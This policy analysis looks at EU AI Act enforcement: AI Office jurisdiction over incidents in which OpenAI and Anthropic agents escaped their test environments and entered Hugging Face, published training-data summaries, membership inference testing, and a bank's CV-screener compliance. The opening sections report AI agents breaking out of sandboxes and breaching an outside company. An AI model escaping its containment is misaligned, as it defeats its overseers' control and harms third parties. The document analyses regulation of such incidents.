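
An unnamed Commission official took a middle position, telling Euronews "We won't enforce in the testing phase" but adding that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for such a rule, but Article 2(8) does not contain one. Its exemption depends on whether the model has reached the market, and it does not mention harm to outsiders.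 Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act, but that similar future incidents may not be reportable. Whether an incident must be reported could therefore depend on details such as which model escaped and whether it was on the market. The AI Office has a good case if the model was already on the market, but a much weaker one if the provider had never released it.

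### What each reading would let the AI Office see

| Reading of the Act | What the AI Office could demand | What it could not demand |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release is exempt | Documents on released models, including the test results that the provider must record | Logs, security arrangements and risk assessments for models still in testing |
| The Act applies once an escape affects the EU market | Records of the escape and of the safeguards that failed, and probably access to the model | Records of tests in which nothing escaped, or of escapes that affected only other parts of the world |
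| Duties run from pre-training to retirement | Risk assessments, security measures and incident records for unreleased models as well | Little that bears on systemic risk |

Under the first reading, the AI Office would have to wait until a provider released the model, and might never see the records if the provider abandoned it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that providers can say they have fixed the problem, or have shut down one model and switched to another. Under the second reading, the AI Office could see the records sooner, but only after an outside organisation had suffered a breach. It could not ask about an agent that only partly escaped its test environment, even though that would reveal the same weakness without harming anyone.

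OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Pandit suggested checking whether they have kept these commitments. For models on the market, the AI Office could do so without first settling how far the exemption extends. It could ask, for instance, whether OpenAI revised its risk assessment for the models it sells after its agents entered Hugging Face.

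### Thirty-six people

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began, according to Stan. Pisonero Hernández's broader count, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, found 40 people working on AI safety in June 2026. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* gives a total of more than 125 staff in July, with further growth expected, so the 140 in Pisonero Hernández's title may include posts that were still vacant.

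The think tank Pour Demain recommends having 160 staff to supervise models by 2030. That would be four times the number working on safety in June, and more than the whole AI Office employed. The comparison is rough, because supervising models also includes copyright and documentation, which safety staff may not handle. Still, the evaluation unit has about one person for each of the more than 30 companies to be questioned.

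Checking providers' answers takes many more people than sending the questions. If a provider says its test environment is secure, someone has to understand how the environment works and, ideally, try to break out of it. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and other organisations point out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify such declarations, for example about computing power and test results. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

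### Formal proceedings in preparation

By 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no model evaluation, formal proceedings or fine in either case. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

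The timing of the incidents could limit any fine. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their breaches in July, so the agents escaped before fines became possible on 2 August. EU law generally does not allow a penalty for conduct before the penalty existed, even if the duty already applied. The Commission would have a stronger case for a fine if it showed a failure that continued after 2 August, such as a risk assessment the provider never revised, or a misleading answer to one of its requests. Corrective measures are not penalties, so the Commission could still ask for safer test environments if the Act covers the tests.

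## Training data: the public summary and what regulators can see behind it

Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the data it used to train the model. Some of the AI Office's letters of August 2026 went to providers that had not published one or had not answered informal questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

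The public summary is often the only account of the training data available to an employer whose CV screener runs on another company's model. Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires it to be "sufficiently detailed" and to follow a template from the AI Office. Recital 107 says it should be "generally comprehensive" instead of technically detailed, so that copyright holders and others can enforce their rights. Providers of openly licensed models must also publish a summary, although the Act exempts most of them from other documentation.

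### The template, field by field

The template is annexed to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage of training, from pre-training on large amounts of text to fine-tuning. It does not cover documents that a product retrieves at runtime, unless the model is trained on them.

| Field | What the provider must give | What it may leave out |
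|---|---|---|
| Provider and model | Contact details, model versions, date of EU release, any model it modified | The data behind the modified model |
| Size | One of three bands for each type of data, such as text or images | The exact size and the mix of sources |
| Content | Types of content, languages, latest collection date | Regional or demographic make-up, unless readily available, relevant and practicable to describe |
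| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" one | Names of smaller ones |
| Licensed data | Whether it has commercial licences, and for which types of data | Licensors, titles and amounts |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones, if publicly known | Names of the rest |
| Crawled websites | Crawler names and behaviour, collection period, kinds of site, top 10% of domains | The other domains, individual pages and works |
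| User data | Whether prompts or data from its other services went into training, and which services | Amounts |
| Synthetic data | Names of the marketed models that generated it, and a description of any others | Amounts |
| Other sources | A description, for example of data that people labelled | Amounts |
| Processing | Steps taken to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Specific details of the filtering |

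The size bands are wide. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A model trained on 2 billion tokens and one trained on 9 trillion would fall in the same band, although the second had 4,500 times as much text. Open Future, which had proposed precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, criticises this choice in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*.

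A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets used for that type of data. A provider that used 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets would have to name any dataset above 300 billion tokens. But if the text came from forty datasets of 250 billion tokens each, the provider would not have to name any of them, and a general description would be enough. Providers must not split up a dataset to get below the threshold.

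The provider must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content it took from each. A few big sites hold much of the web's text, so this list could account for most of what the provider collected, but it would omit most small sites, such as a photographer's portfolio or a local newspaper. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

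Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, pointed out that it was unclear how to measure size and whether to calculate the 10% for each type of data or for all of it together. These choices could change the list considerably. Video files are much larger than text files, so a provider that ranked domains by total file size could end up with a list of video sites and hardly any newspapers. The template calls for a ranking that is representative across types of data but gives no method for producing one.

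The rule on licensed data makes sense for copyright, because a publisher that sold its archive already knows about the sale. It is much less helpful to an auditor looking for the source of a bias. In its notice, the Commission expects the summary to help integrators judge the data's diversity and guard against discrimination, but the field on demographic make-up is one of the easiest to leave nearly empty.

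Owners of websites that are not on the list can ask the provider whether it used their content. The Commission recommends that providers answer in good faith, but they do not have to.

### What the summary for GPT-6 Astra offers a reader

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, covers one of the company's most capable models. It names OpenAI Ireland Ltd in Dublin as the provider. It states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one, so readers do not need another model's summary to understand where the data came from.

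The information on types and quantities of data applies to GPT-6 Astra and to all later releases in the model's life cycle. This is convenient for OpenAI but could confuse a software firm that switches to a newer release. The European Commission allows several versions to share a summary only if its content would be the same for each. If a provider trains a model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The firm would have to look for an updated summary, because the first one does not cover data OpenAI added later.

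The firm behind the CV screener would probably want to know which languages the model learned from and whether OpenAI had trained it on customers' prompts, and the template has fields for both. The firm might also want to know whether the data included real CVs or portrayed women and men in different jobs. The template has no field for CVs, and OpenAI would have to discuss the portrayal of women and men only if it had the information readily available and considered it relevant and practicable to describe.

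A separate OpenAI disclosure, required by a California law, is similarly general. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that it lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. Copyright holders cannot learn from it whether OpenAI used their work. Orr also notes that readers cannot use such statements to compare how training data might affect different groups of people, and the auditor of a hiring tool needs that comparison most.

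*GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, grades the GPT-6 Astra summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. It gives the same grades to five summaries for other OpenAI models, so the company has probably not changed its approach much between models.

### How many providers have published a summary

The duty began in August 2025, but the biggest companies published very little in the first months. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that providers such as Google published short passages naming broad categories of data, far less than the template requires.

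Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for summaries in January 2026 using search engines, model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller providers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that Microsoft had not labelled as the required summary.

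They scored all five documents against 242 criteria. A document received a full point, half a point or nothing on each, and important criteria counted for more. "Transparency" covered whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct. "Usefulness" covered whether readers could find it, understand it and act on it.

| Model and provider | Transparency | Usefulness | A weakness the scorers noted |
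|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% | Some irrelevant text |
| Bielik v3, SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% | Refers readers to other documents for its public datasets |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% | No contact details for the company itself |
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% | Hard to save a copy; one field missing |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% | Whole sections missing, including the one on user data |

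Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by stating that it follows the laws on personal information. The good scores also need careful interpretation. Bria trained its model only on licensed data. The template requires very little information about such data, so Bria's document could score well while revealing almost nothing about the content. The scorers also worked only from the documents and could not check the answers against the training data.

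Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3 shows another gap. SmolLM3 is a modified version of an earlier model, but the summary gave no details of that model's data. The scorers assumed the earlier model came out before August 2025, in which case its own summary is not due until August 2027. Someone tracing the data behind a recent model may therefore reach an older model that has no summary yet.

Leading providers had still not published any summaries to assess in March 2026, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. On 7 August, around the start of enforcement, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that the lab had found 39 summaries. By early December the lab had found 80 and had listed 46 models that it believed still needed one. These figures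 suggest that the threat of fines had an effect, but they do not give a compliance rate, because one summary can cover several models and the lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary. Among Chinese providers, the lab had found a summary only from MiniMax in August, but by December it had also found some from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

In December, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models that escaped from testing, was still listed as missing a public summary of its training data. OpenAI had published a summary for a related model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The AI Accountability Lab noted that OpenAI might not need a separate one for Sol if Sol was based on Luna and did not differ significantly from it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the missing summary breaks the rules.

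The quality of the summaries has improved less than their number. In August, the lab's grades averaged around C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The highest grades in December went mostly to small or publicly funded projects, such as Apertus and the French company Pleias, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got Cs and Ds. The smaller projects' results make it hard to argue that the template is too demanding for a large company.

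The most important omission was the list of websites. As of August, the lab had found no provider that named the specific sites it had crawled, although the template explicitly requires this. Most providers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that comes out in dated editions, but did not say which editions. If they had, a publisher could check whether its pages were in the archive at the time. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, which leaves open when it collected the rest. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI lists its own on a general help page about the AI Act, and the lab had to follow several links to reach them.

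Orr reports that the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford researchers rate how open AI companies are about their models, also found training data to be among the most opaque subjects, especially how companies acquire the data and what it is like. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the same index, shows what a company may disclose instead. Anthropic explained that its crawler obeys website owners' instructions and stays out of password-protected pages. Owners can look for the crawler's visits to their own sites, but this does not show anyone else what Anthropic collected.

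Better summaries would still leave out the reasons for a provider's choices. Orr argues that these reasons matter as much as the contents because they determine whose data ends up in the model. He cites research suggesting that crawlers can favour older, well-connected, English-language sites, depending on how they select pages. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares data disclosures to nutrition labels and finds that policymakers have made too little use of research on which disclosures work. For the hiring tool, a list of a million domains would probably be less useful than a page on how the provider filtered out text about particular groups.

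### What the Commission can demand beyond the summary

Checking a summary properly requires comparing it with the training data. The Act gives regulators three powers that might allow this, but only Article 74(12) mentions datasets.

| Power | Who can use it | What the text covers |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Commission | Documentation and additional information from model providers |
| Article 92 and the implementing regulation | Commission | Access to the model, including source code, weights and hosting infrastructure |
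| Article 74(12) | National authorities | Documentation and datasets used to develop high-risk systems |

The best argument for using Article 91 is that the Commission needs information about the data to assess whether a provider has published an accurate summary, as required. The AI Office can hardly tell whether a list contains the top 10% of domains without a record of every domain and the amount of text taken from it. It could demand this record without asking for the text.

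A provider might reply that information about a dataset is different from the dataset itself. Article 74(12) lists documentation and datasets separately, which suggests that lawmakers named datasets when they wanted regulators to have them. Requiring a provider to hand over the full dataset might also be disproportionate. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens, at roughly four characters each, comes to about 40 terabytes of plain text. It would contain personal data and copyrighted works, and a leaked copy would be valuable to competitors.

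Article 91 probably allows the Commission to demand records about the data, such as crawl logs, lists of sources and filtering rules. It may also allow the Commission to request samples, or the results of searches the provider runs on its own machines. The Commission would find it much harder to justify demanding the whole corpus, and would rarely need it.

The AI Office's checks are also limited. The European Commission says in its notice that the office may verify whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but will not check the data work by work or establish whether the provider used specific content. A novelist who wants to know whether her book is in the corpus will need a court or the provider's voluntary help. The Commission would have more freedom in an investigation of systemic risk. It could, for instance, ask whether the data included instructions for making a dangerous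 pathogen, because this concerns the model's abilities and not a particular author's rights.

Article 92 offers regulators another route to the training data. The European Commission's implementing regulation has an open-ended list that includes "internal access" and whatever access the provider's employees have. The regulation does not name training data, but some employees presumably work with it every day. Article 92(5) also helps a little, because it requires providers to "supply the information requested" (European Commission's online edition of the Act).

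Article 92 may not cover training data, because it is about access to a model. The implementing regulation likewise refers to "all the elements" of the model that the evaluation requires. A finished model runs without its training data, so a provider can reasonably argue that the data is not one of its elements. The Commission could answer that evaluation results are sometimes hard to interpret without the data. For example, a high score on a test means much less if the test questions were in the training data. This is a good reason to want the data, but a court might still find that the text does not cover it. It would be safer for the Commission to request the relevant records under Article 91 and use Article 92 for the model.

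### Whether national authorities can reach another company's corpus

National authorities have a clearer right to see training data, but it may apply to the company that built the high-risk system rather than the one that trained the underlying model. *Article 74* of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give market surveillance authorities "full access" to the training, validation and testing data used to develop those systems. Access can be remote, and is limited to what is relevant and necessary for the authority's tasks. To get source code, an authority must also show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and that tests based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

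For the CV screener, the authority could see the software firm's own data, such as the applications it used to fine-tune the model and the test CVs it used to check the scores. It is less clear whether the authority could also demand the model company's corpus.

The wording of Article 74(12) gives the authority some grounds for requesting the general-purpose model's training data. The Act's definition of "provider" includes companies that develop general-purpose models, and the article does not limit the duty to give access to the provider of the high-risk system. The CV screener could not rank anyone without the model, so the model's training data did, in a sense, contribute to the screener's development. If the rule does not cover that data, "full access" would give the authority a few thousand CVs but none of the trillions of words the model was trained on.

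But the model company has good arguments too. Article 74 deals with the supervision of AI systems, and elsewhere the Act uses the phrase "providers of general-purpose AI models" for rules that cover them. The Commission alone supervises those providers, so a national authority that demanded their data directly would bypass the Commission. The model company also collected its corpus for general use, perhaps years before anyone thought of the screener.

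Paul and Nandy (2026) argue in *Governance-as-Code* that, under the Act, a company building on someone else's model (an integrator) relies on the provider's summary of the training data and has to document only the data it controls, including its fine-tuning data and any documents the product looks up while running. Their argument concerns the integrator's duties, so it does not settle what an authority may demand from the provider. But it still favours the provider, because if the integrator does not have to account for the model's training data, the authority will find it harder to show that it needs that data to check the integrator's compliance.

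Paul and Nandy also built software that checks compliance automatically. For the underlying model, it verifies that a summary exists and that a computer can read it. Given the state of the published summaries, this is a very weak check, since a summary with no list of websites could pass.

The narrower reading of Article 74(12) seems more likely to prevail when the model and the screener belong to different companies. The authority's case for access to the training data would be much stronger if the model company sold the screener itself, because that company would then both hold the data and be the provider of the high-risk system. A dispute over a hiring tool is unlikely before December 2027, when the high-risk duties start.

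### Testing whether a text was in the training data

People who cannot see the training data sometimes try to infer its contents from the model. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, and it tends to predict text from its training data slightly better than similar text outside it. In membership inference, a tester measures how well the model predicts a text and concludes that the text was in the training data if the prediction is unusually good.

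Suppose a job board suspects that an AI company copied CVs from its site. It tests 10,000 of them with a method that flags 60% of texts that were in the training data and 5% of texts that were not. If the company had used 100 of the CVs, the test would flag about 60 of them and about 495 of the other 9,900. Only 11% of the flagged CVs would have been in the data. If the company had used 5,000, the test would flag about 3,000 correctly and 250 wrongly, and 92% of the flags would be right. The job board does not know how many CVs the company used, so it cannot tell how much to trust a flag on any one of them.

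Real tests on large models often do worse than this. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the strongest known methods on models with up to a billion parameters. In realistic settings, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the method would identify the training text less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many verdicts on individual texts were so unstable that they were statistically no better than a coin flip. Large models are trained on most texts only once or a few times, among trillions of words, so a single text usually leaves little trace.

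The 5% error rate in the example is also hard to measure. The job board needs CVs that it knows were not in the training data but that otherwise resemble the suspected ones. It could use CVs written after the model's release, but these would mention newer software and more recent dates, and the model might predict them less well for that reason alone. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2025) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this problem makes the method unsound as proof. A reliable error rate would require knowing how the model would behave if its provider had trained it without the disputed text. Outsiders do not have such a model, and training one would be far too expensive.

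The Commission could run better membership inference tests than the job board, because it can demand a model's weights and calculate the probabilities directly. Many commercial interfaces do not return probabilities for text that a user submits. But the weights would not solve the problem of the error rate. A negative test result is also weak evidence, since a model may have learned from a text without predicting it noticeably better. A provider's search of its own corpus would give a much clearer answer, if the Commission could trust the provider to run it honestly. Membership inference is therefore most useful to a regulator as a reason to ask for records.

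Zhang and colleagues accept two kinds of evidence as sound. One is extraction, in which a model reproduces a passage so long that it is very unlikely to have done so by chance. Extraction shows that the passage was in the training data, but not where the provider got it, because the same text may have appeared on several websites.

The other uses planted text. The job board could generate 1,000 random strings, hide one of them on its site and keep the other 999 secret. If the model was not trained on the published string, it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting that string better than all the others. The job board knows this error rate because it chose the string at random, so it does not need a second model for comparison. But it has to plant the string before the model company collects the data, so the method cannot help a site whose CVs have already been copied.

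## A bank's recruitment tool built on another company's model

An organisation that builds a hiring tool on another company's model must show that the tool complies with the Act, although that company holds much of the evidence. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* breaks this task into 488 questions. Clara Punzi and colleagues at three universities in Pisa wrote the paper with software developers and compliance staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

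In the study, the bank builds the tool and its own personnel department uses it, so the bank is both integrator and deployer. An auditor could therefore get the tool's instructions, settings and hiring records from the bank, but would still have to go to another company for information about the model itself.

The study offers a toolkit but does not measure compliance. Punzi and colleagues wrote the questions for an abstract recruitment system and did not report how many could be answered for a real tool. They leave trials with users to later research, and no job applicants or civil society groups took part. Their conclusion that integrators lack essential information therefore rests on legal analysis and talks with the bank's staff.

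Paul and Nandy, by contrast, tested their compliance software on two business products. The software's 43 automatic checks found everything a manual expert audit had found, with about 75% less labour. Neither product was a hiring tool, though, and a yes-or-no check is much narrower than most of the bank's questions.

### From CV to shortlist

The bank's tool works in five stages. It first extracts facts such as degrees, jobs and dates from each CV and job description (parsing). It then turns them into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. To score an applicant, it measures how similar the CV's vector is to the job's, or uses a language model to score the two texts directly. It ranks the applicants by score into a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final decision.

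The scoring method affects what an auditor can check. Older tools that count shared keywords show exactly which words raised a score. If the tool compares vectors, the auditor can repeat the comparison, but the individual numbers have no obvious meaning. If the language model gives the score, the auditor has no separate calculation to repeat and can only send the text again and compare the answers.

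Errors also carry over from one stage to the next. If the model leaves out a foreign diploma during parsing, the scoring stage never receives it, and the applicant looks less qualified than she is. The toolkit therefore covers bias and accuracy at each stage, not just in the final ranking.

### What the bank can answer alone

Punzi and colleagues derived 94 requirements from Articles 9 to 15 of the Act and from Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation for high-risk systems. Each requirement has between one and 22 questions, and the bank has to show that it meets all 94 requirements. The table simplifies five of the questions. Its middle column mostly follows the evidence the study suggests.

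| Question | What the bank can show | What only the model company knows |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool put any group at a disadvantage? | Scores for test CVs that differ by group, or with one item removed | Which training data caused a bias, and what the company did about it |
| What does the score measure, and how does the tool calculate it? | Its instructions to the model, its settings and its reasons for choosing them | How the model was trained to judge such texts |
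| Why did an applicant get a low score? | How the score changes when one item in the CV changes | The model's internal values for that CV |
| What happens if the model fails? | Backup plans, alerts and records of unusual scores | Known faults, and incidents at other customers |
| What happens if the model changes? | Version records and repeated tests on the same CVs | What changed, and when the next change is due |

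The bank can do a lot of bias testing by itself, but it needs enough test CVs. One question in the toolkit is whether the sample is large enough to compare groups. Suppose the tool shortlists 10 of 50 test applicants with a disability, or 20%. With so few CVs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 31%. With 1,000 CVs and the same shortlisting rate, the range would shrink to about 17.5% to 22.5%. The bank can get this precision by testing more CVs, without the model company's help.

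The question about calculating the score is harder. It includes whether the bank can see the whole calculation, including the parts that other companies' components carry out. With a closed model, it cannot. The bank can explain that it asked for a score from 0 to 100 for how well a CV fits a job, but not how the model arrived at, say, 74. The study suggests using the model company's model card as evidence, but a model card is a short description of a model and its known limits, so it is unlikely to explain a particular score.

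This also affects applicants, because Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. The bank could prompt the model to explain a low score, but the toolkit warns that such explanations may be unreliable. Changing one item in the application at a time and comparing the scores would be safer. If adding a missing certificate raises the score from 61 to 78, the bank can tell the applicant that its absence lowered the score, without knowing how the model works inside.

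The bank depends most on the model company's cooperation when the model's version changes. The toolkit includes questions about how the bank makes sure that changes to a rented model do not lead to inconsistent results, and how much inconsistency it considers negligible. The bank can set a limit and test against it, although detecting unannounced changes from outside is difficult. It must also decide whether a change is a "substantial modification" that requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. It can hardly decide this unless the model company tells it what changed.

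The bank can cause similar problems itself. Paul and Nandy describe a hypothetical chatbot whose error rate rises from 4% to 9% after its owner updates the documents it looks up. The model's weights have not changed, so nobody repeats the assessment.

An openly published model would help with some of this. The bank could keep using the old version for as long as it liked and estimate how much each part of a CV contributed to a score, but it would still not have the training data.

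### Whether the data rules cover the model's training

The toolkit's data quality questions cover only the bank's test data, because the bank does not train or fine-tune the model. Under this reading of Article 10, the bank must show that its test CVs are representative, but it does not have to show the same for the text the model company used for training.

In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) proposes that a supplier that has trained a model should describe the model's training, validation and testing data to the integrator. The description would include quality checks, known gaps and the results of any bias tests.

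The study's reading is easier to apply, since no bank could check trillions of words. But it exempts by far the largest body of data behind the tool from the Act's rules on data quality. Schnurr's proposal would give the bank a description of the model's training data to compare with its own test results. For example, if the model company had found few CVs from older workers in its data, the bank would know to test the tool for age bias.

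### Two sets of documentation

The Act requires model companies to write two sets of documentation. Annex XI lists what they must keep for the AI Office and national authorities, and the shorter Annex XII lists what they must give integrators.

According to the European Commission, integrators learn what the model is for, how to connect to it, its architecture and size, and the type, origin and curation of its training data. The information for authorities also covers the training process, computing resources and energy use. Punzi and colleagues point out that it includes the reasons for the main design choices and the assumptions behind them. According to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for model providers, it also includes the results of the model company's evaluations.

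The bank would find the model's evaluation results and the reasons for its design especially useful. If the model company had tested how the model rates CVs from different groups, the results could be in the documentation for the authorities, which the bank would have no automatic right to see.

The Code of Practice keeps this split. Each item on its Model Documentation Form is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or integrators. Authorities receive their items only on request, and only those strictly necessary for the task (European Commission, 2025). One such task is checking a high-risk system built on another company's model. An authority might therefore learn things about the bank's tool that the bank does not know, and its duty of confidentiality would limit what it could pass on.

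Article 53 makes Annex XII a minimum and also requires the model company's documentation to enable integrators to comply with their own duties. If the company supplies every item in Annex XII and the bank still cannot complete its assessment, the bank can argue that the documentation is inadequate. The model company can answer that the same article protects its trade secrets.

### The written agreement

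The Act leaves much of the rest to a contract. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The July 2026 amendment added the words "AI model", so the European Commission's current text clearly covers model companies. For hiring tools, the duty begins in December 2027 with the other high-risk rules.

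Article 25(4) does not list what the agreement must contain. The same amendment added such a list to Article 25(2), which covers companies that turn someone else's finished system into a high-risk one. The bank could start negotiations from that list (documentation, known failures and test access), but the model company does not have to accept it.

Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of freely licensed tools and components from its requirement to sign an agreement with integrators, but it does not exempt suppliers of general-purpose models. A company that publishes an open model may therefore need an agreement with every integrator that uses it to build a high-risk system, even if the company is exempt from writing documentation for them. Thousands of firms may have downloaded the model without contacting the company, so it is hard to see how this could work unless the licence itself counts as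 the agreement.

The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, but had not done so when Punzi and colleagues wrote their study. The wording of its mandate is slightly out of date because it refers to suppliers of "tools, services, components or processes", while the duty to have an agreement now lists models separately. This probably makes little difference, because a model can count as a component and the terms would be voluntary.

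The bank could borrow from other templates in the meantime:

- A group of public buyers has model clauses for purchasing high-risk AI, with support from the Commission. The European Commission (2025) calls them a working document that does not reflect its official position. They are for a public body buying a finished system, so the bank would have to adapt them considerably.
- The SCL AI Group's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), from a society of technology lawyers, include a clause on third parties that supply the provider of a system. This is closer to the bank's situation, but has no official standing.

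The European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use* contains terms for data contracts and standard clauses for cloud contracts. Similar terms for AI models would help small software firms most, because they usually have to accept the model company's standard contract, while a large bank has lawyers and some bargaining power.

### When there is no contract with the model company

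Many businesses rent models through a cloud company that offers models from several developers. If the bank does this, it has a contract with the cloud company but perhaps none with the developer. Schnurr uses this as one of three examples of why Article 25(4) is difficult to apply.

In the second example, an integrator builds on a finished assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot, which itself uses a third company's models, OpenAI's GPT. The third example is an agent that combines several models and calls on outside services, such as a search engine. The search company may not know that its results are influencing a hiring decision, and the integrator cannot realistically sign a contract with every service the agent might use.

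Schnurr compares two ways for information to reach the integrator. The integrator could sign an agreement with each supplier, as the wording of Article 25(4) suggests, or each company could get the information from its direct supplier and pass it on. He prefers the second option because it uses existing contracts. He finds some support for it in recital 88, which refers to parts that the provider itself has incorporated into its system.

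The cloud company would have to ask the developer for test results and notices of changes, and forward them to the bank. This is practical, but it has a weakness that Schnurr partly acknowledges. Article 25(4) does not specify what the developer owes the cloud company, and Schnurr recommends applying the article's duties only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. The cloud company would then owe the bank information it does not have, while the developer, which has it, would owe the bank nothing under this provision. Schnurr asks for official guidance on how far up the supply chain the duties should extend.

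The developer must provide the Annex XII documentation even if it has no contract with the bank, because the duty applies to integrators in general. The European Commission says that developers must make the documentation available without waiting for a request. If the bank rents the model through a cloud company, it therefore risks losing the additional help but not the basic documentation.

### How much a model company should have to disclose

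Schnurr makes a serious case for limits. A popular model may have thousands of integrators, and answering broad or speculative questions from all of them would be expensive and could delay answers to more important questions. Details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, and test results could help competitors. If the duties are too heavy or too vague, suppliers may refuse to let anyone use their models for high-risk purposes. This could mean fewer good tools in fields such as medicine, where they might help most.

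Schnurr would let suppliers exempt themselves by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms. Article 25(4) has no such exemption, and the July amendment did not add one. Under his proposal, a supplier would remain bound if it knew about and accepted a high-risk use, or advertised its model for one. CERRE members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft contributed to the series that includes the paper, and Microsoft has an obvious interest in the rules for suppliers. Schnurr is solely responsible for the paper's conclusions.

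The case for more disclosure starts with liability. Punzi and colleagues emphasise that the integrator remains legally responsible for the conformity assessment, even though the model company has the data, the expertise and most of the bargaining power. If the bank certifies a tool it does not understand well enough, applicants bear the consequences. The threat of withdrawal is also less alarming for hiring than for medicine, because employers managed without language models until recently. A model company that will not answer basic questions about bias may not be a good supplier for hiring tools.

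Schnurr's test for deciding between these positions is that a supplier should provide, at a minimum, what the integrator needs for compliance and cannot reasonably find out itself. The bank can measure differences between groups, so the model company need not repeat those tests. But the bank cannot discover planned changes, known faults or incidents at other customers. This information takes fairly little effort to share and reveals few secrets, so the agreement should cover it first. Schnurr adds that the integrator may ask for more the more a supplied part affects the system's risks. A model that reads and scores every CV would affect them greatly.

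Information about training data is more sensitive. Schnurr suggests matching the channel to the secrecy of the information:

| Type of information | Channel |
|---|---|
| General, such as the model's purpose and main functions | Publication |
| Specific to the customer or moderately sensitive, such as performance tests | Direct exchange under a confidentiality agreement |
| Highly sensitive, such as data sources and security flaws | An authority or a trusted third party that checks it |

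For the last type, a third party could check the information and report its conclusion to the bank. Article 25(4) does not provide for this, but a contract could. Sending the information to an authority instead of the bank would depart further from the article, because the supplier's duty under it is to the bank.

Schnurr also wants agreements to specify which company has to contact the other, and when. The model company should announce updates without being asked, because the bank may not know about them. The bank should ask for specific information when it needs it, for instance after a run of strange scores. It should also report serious problems to the model company, since other customers may have the same ones.

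### Complaining to the Commission

The bank can also use the Commission's complaints channel for integrators, which is based on Article 89(2). The bank qualifies even if it never sells its tool, because it puts the tool into service for its own use. It must explain on the complaint form why it counts as an integrator.

Article 89 requires a complaint to give the model company's contact point, the facts, the provisions concerned and the reasons for suspecting an infringement. The European Commission accepts complaints in any official EU language and encourages supporting documents. The bank might attach the documentation it received and a list of the missing Annex XII items.

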